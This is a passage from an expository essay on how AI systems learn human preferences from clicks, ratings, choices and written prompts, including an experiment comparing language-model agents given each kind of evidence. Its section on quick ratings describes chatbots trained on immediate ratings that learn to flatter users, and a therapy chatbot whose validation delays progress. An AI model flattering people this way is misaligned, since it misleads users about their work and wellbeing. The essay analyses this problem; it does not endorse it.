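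The model also treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a contested position in the dispute about whether to trust choices. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since no viewing record could establish it. Someone like Caplan could say that Alice wants every video she watches. The assumption is easier to accept here than it was with the cake, because Alice keeps watching before she considers whether to leave. She is more like Aristotle's impetuous person, who acts before deliberating, than Davidson's akratic, who judges that leaving would be better and intentionally stays.

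### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

Many users try to train the algorithm that chooses for them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it takes for them to succeed. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm uses whether the user engages to update its estimate of what kind of user she is, then recommends whatever it predicts will keep her engaged longest.

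In one example, Alice opens a music service while working and wants calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. Suppose she plays ten tracks when she accepts a recommendation of the singer and four when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts both, recommending the singer produces more plays, so the algorithm won't recommend calm music. To change that, she must accept the singer less than 40 per cent of the time, so that the expected number of tracks played per recommendation of the singer falls below four.

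Every refusal costs her something, because she does like the songs. A simplified version of the problem shows how the cost depends on her foresight. Say that accepting the singer is worth 1 to her and accepting calm music is worth 3, and that the algorithm switches to calm music for good after she has refused the singer $n$ times in a row. She multiplies the value of each later recommendation by a further factor of $\gamma$. If she never refuses, she gets $1/(1-\gamma)$. If she refuses $n$ times, she gets nothing at first and then 3 every time, which is worth $3\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing pays only if

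$$\gamma^n>\tfrac{1}{3}$$

With one refusal, $\gamma$ needs to be above 0.33; with five, above 0.80; and with ten, above 0.90. The number of refusals is likely to be high if most other listeners really want the singer, because the algorithm's first guess about Alice depends on what they do.

Shirali proves that a threshold of this kind exists in the full model. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they want. Users who are more short-sighted end up serving the algorithm's objective instead, even though the model lets them commit to a strategy before the algorithm responds. Unfortunately, people with strong present bias have the most to gain from a better algorithm and are probably the least willing to make the effort in advance.

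A small design change makes the task much easier. Shirali considers a button that gives the user no direct benefit and takes a little effort to click, so clicking it signals that system 2 isn't interested. Alice can then enjoy the song and still object to it. If each click lowers her utility by 0.1 and the algorithm needs five clicks rather than five refusals, $\gamma$ only needs to exceed 0.54 instead of 0.80.

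The model optimistically assumes that the algorithm already knows how each kind of user behaves, and that Alice's deliberate side fully controls whether she accepts a recommendation. If she also gives in to impulse when making that decision, she can't carry out the strategy, however far ahead she looks.

It also shows that choices can mislead in a way that earlier sections associated with words. Alice refuses the singer partly to influence what comes next, just as people exaggerate their ratings to influence a shared system. If another company bought the record of her refusals and took them at face value, it would conclude that she dislikes an artist she loves. Once people know that a system is learning from their clicks, they click partly to tell it something. Shirali cites studies by Haupt, Cen and their colleagues that support the idea that people adjust their behaviour for an algorithm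 in this way.

### Quick ratings

A chatbot's developers can avoid some of these problems by asking users whether a reply was good. A rating doesn't depend on how long users stayed, and it lets them complain about a reply that kept them reading. But users usually rate a reply right after reading it, when they know how it made them feel but not yet whether it helped.

Suppose Alice asks a chatbot what it thinks of her job application. One possible reply praises it warmly, and another points out that she has addressed it to the wrong company. Reading the praise is worth 2 to her and reading the correction 1, so by the Boltzmann rule with $k = 1$ she prefers the praise 73 per cent of the time. A week later, the praise has turned out to be worth nothing and the correction 3. If she compared the replies then, she would prefer the correction 95 per cent of the time.

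An algorithm that learns from a thousand quick ratings like these will infer with high confidence that praise is worth 1 point more than the correction. A chatbot trained on that reward will flatter people, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. More ratings won't correct this, for the same reason that observing more meals wouldn't reveal the pull of the cake.

The error is in the human model, which treats Alice's rating of a reply as an evaluation of everything the reply will do for her. The rating accurately reflects how much she liked reading it. She didn't misreport, because she rated the replies sincerely. Nor was this akrasia, because at that moment she had no reason to think the praise was useless, so she wasn't acting against her better judgement.

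Ratings can mislead in the same cases as clicks. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose emotionally validating responses may keep the conversation going while delaying real progress. The user might well rate it highly too. An algorithm that multiplied the evidence from long conversations by the evidence from high ratings, as if the two were independent, would count the same error twice. A rating given a month later would be more independent of both, although fewer people would answer and some would have forgotten the conversation.

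### Instructions and their gaps

An AI agent that books travel or manages money can ask for instructions instead of waiting for ratings, but people leave things out of their instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller meant what she said, but she also cared about layovers and didn't think to say so.

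In principle, words can be more precise than choices. A short list of past choices fits many different preferences, while a person who understood her own preferences perfectly could write them down. Ellis and Huang used choices between lotteries to test which works better in practice.

The participants were adults in the United States, recruited online between February and April 2026. Each went through these steps:

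1. They made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Two pairs were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment. Five were hard. The other six tested for well-known departures from standard economic theory.
2. They wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on it.
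3. They decided whether to give an agent their choices or their prompt.
4. They made 13 new choices of a similar kind, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

Each person's bonus depended on one of the decisions, either one they had made themselves in the last step or one an agent had made for them, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt. The researchers excluded 6 people whose prompts included nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted in text they might not have written, leaving 267 people.

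For each person, the researchers set up two agents with Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One received the 13 choices and the other received the prompt. Each then predicted the 13 new choices.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
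| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is small but statistically clear, and it appeared for all three kinds of question. Most of each score comes from what a language model would guess about anybody. The choices added 9 points to that baseline, and the prompts added 6.

Two hard choices were enough to do as well as a prompt, and so were two from the group that tested for departures from standard theory. Two easy ones weren't, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. The language model also seems to have made good use of the choices. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 per cent of the new ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from the agent's 74 per cent.

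### Why the prompts did worse

The prompts fell short because of how people wrote them, not because words could not express their preferences. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a description of each person's preferences from that person's 13 choices. An agent given only this description did about as well as one given the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own averaged 239. People wrote far more often about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, and Claude wrote far more often about "expected value". When a person's own prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's, the gap between the two agents also tended to be smaller, though similarity explained very little of the variation.

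Individual results varied widely around these averages. The choices were the better predictor for 46 per cent of participants, the prompt was better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest.

Part of the difference depends on whether people follow expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Suppose Alice prefers $10 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $15. Under the theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change her preference, so she should prefer a 25 per cent chance of $10 to a 20 per cent chance of $15. Many people switch to the larger prize. The experiment gave each participant four opportunities to make a switch of this general type, in either direction, and three quarters did so at least once.

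Each additional switch was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent given the prompt and 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Among people who never switched, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Someone who cares only about average payment can say so in one sentence, but someone who cares a great deal about certainty when it is available, and hardly at all about small differences in probability otherwise, has much more to explain.

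People couldn't tell which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent gave their agent the information that worked better, which is not statistically different from chance. The problem was mistaken expectations rather than carelessness, since 82 per cent picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who relied on their prompts expected the prompts to do better, but on average the choices did. Those who relied on their choices were right on average, but greatly overestimated the advantage. So an AI company can't determine what an agent should learn from simply by letting each user decide.

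### Later choices as the yardstick

The experiment measures how well an agent predicts what people choose later. That is a reasonable test for lotteries, where few people feel tempted by one option while judging another to be better, but it would be a poor test for Alice's lunch.

Suppose a researcher repeats the experiment with cake and toast. Alice eats cake at 12 of her first 13 meals, writes "Bring me avocado toast", and then eats cake at 12 of the next 13. An agent that learns from her choices will always bring cake and match 92 per cent of her later meals. An agent that follows her prompt will match 8 per cent. Whether Alice loves cake or eats it against her better judgement, the researcher would report that she communicates far better through her choices. The test can't detect akrasia because it scores agents against her later choices. If those contain the same weakness as her earlier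 ones, an agent scores higher by reproducing it.

Ellis and Huang note that when stated and revealed preferences diverge because of present bias or social desirability, a person's true preferences may be unclear, which makes it harder to judge how well an agent has done.

The difficulty may already affect the lottery results. Choices had their greatest advantage among people who broke expected utility theory most often. The independence rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment forbids the kind of switch these people made. When participants in that experiment saw that their choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices to fit it in about a third of the conflicts. Some of Ellis and Huang's participants might have done the same. For them, an agent that predicted every switch would have copied what they would call mistakes. A prompt that left out the switches would have scored worse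 on prediction but might have served them better.

A researcher could instead test the agents by showing people what each one had chosen for them and why, then asking which set of decisions they would rather keep. That test would favour considered judgement, just as the present one favours choices. It would also bring back the problems of asking people what they prefer, since they might approve of an agent's reasons because those reasons sound sensible.

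### Which evidence does the agent follow?

Real agents often have both kinds of evidence, and someone has to decide what they do when the two conflict. At present, what they do seems to depend partly on which company trained the model. Ellis and Huang repeated their analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar overall results. They then looked at the cases, about a quarter of the total for each model, in which the agent with the choices and the agent with the prompt made different predictions. They gave another agent both the choices and the prompt, so that it had to side with one or the other.

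Claude followed the prompt in 67 per cent of these cases and GPT in 49 per cent. The researchers link this to training, saying that Anthropic's method gives priority to a user's stated goals in a way that OpenAI's reliance on human feedback doesn't. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and the participants knew that the agent would be Claude, which may have affected what they wrote. In practice, someone who writes "avoid risk" after a series of risky choices could get noticeably different investments from two agents with identical information, and she would get no notice that either agent had resolved a conflict between her words and her behaviour.

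The economists Gans and Holden (2026) ask in the title of a working paper, *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) accepts that inferring preferences from choices is practical, because behaviour gives an AI system data it can obtain and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But it objects that nobody has explained why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system does. Satisfying them may be only a very weak proxy for something that matters more, such as happiness or autonomy.

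The same paper points out that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people meet in real life. An agent can't learn from a record of Alice's lunches what she would want in a medical emergency, but she could write that down tonight. Instructions have a clear advantage in rare, important or entirely new situations, where an agent is also least able to learn from its mistakes.

### The costs of doing what people say

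The two-system model gives some support to the idea that a platform should stop counting clicks and show people what they say they want, provided that they say it when impulse isn't in control. If Alice told the video app on Sunday to pause after every video, so that she had time to consider leaving, her sessions could be worth 4 instead of 1.

But a system that ranks content by stated preferences has all the problems of relying on what people say. People who ask for documentaries may be describing the viewers they would like to be. If the app shows Alice only documentaries and she closes it after a minute, she misses the comedy she would have enjoyed and doesn't watch a documentary either. As the example with rising value showed, content with some pull can be worth more to her than content with none, and she may not think to ask for it. Some users will also exaggerate their preferences once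 they know that their statements control the ranking.

People can also sincerely ask for things that are bad for them or for others. Someone may want to see only posts that agree with them, or only posts that mock their opponents. They may want this after calm reflection rather than in a moment of weakness, so a platform that complied would be following their considered preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that preferences may be misinformed or harmful, or may have adapted to bad circumstances, and argues that there must be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to other people.
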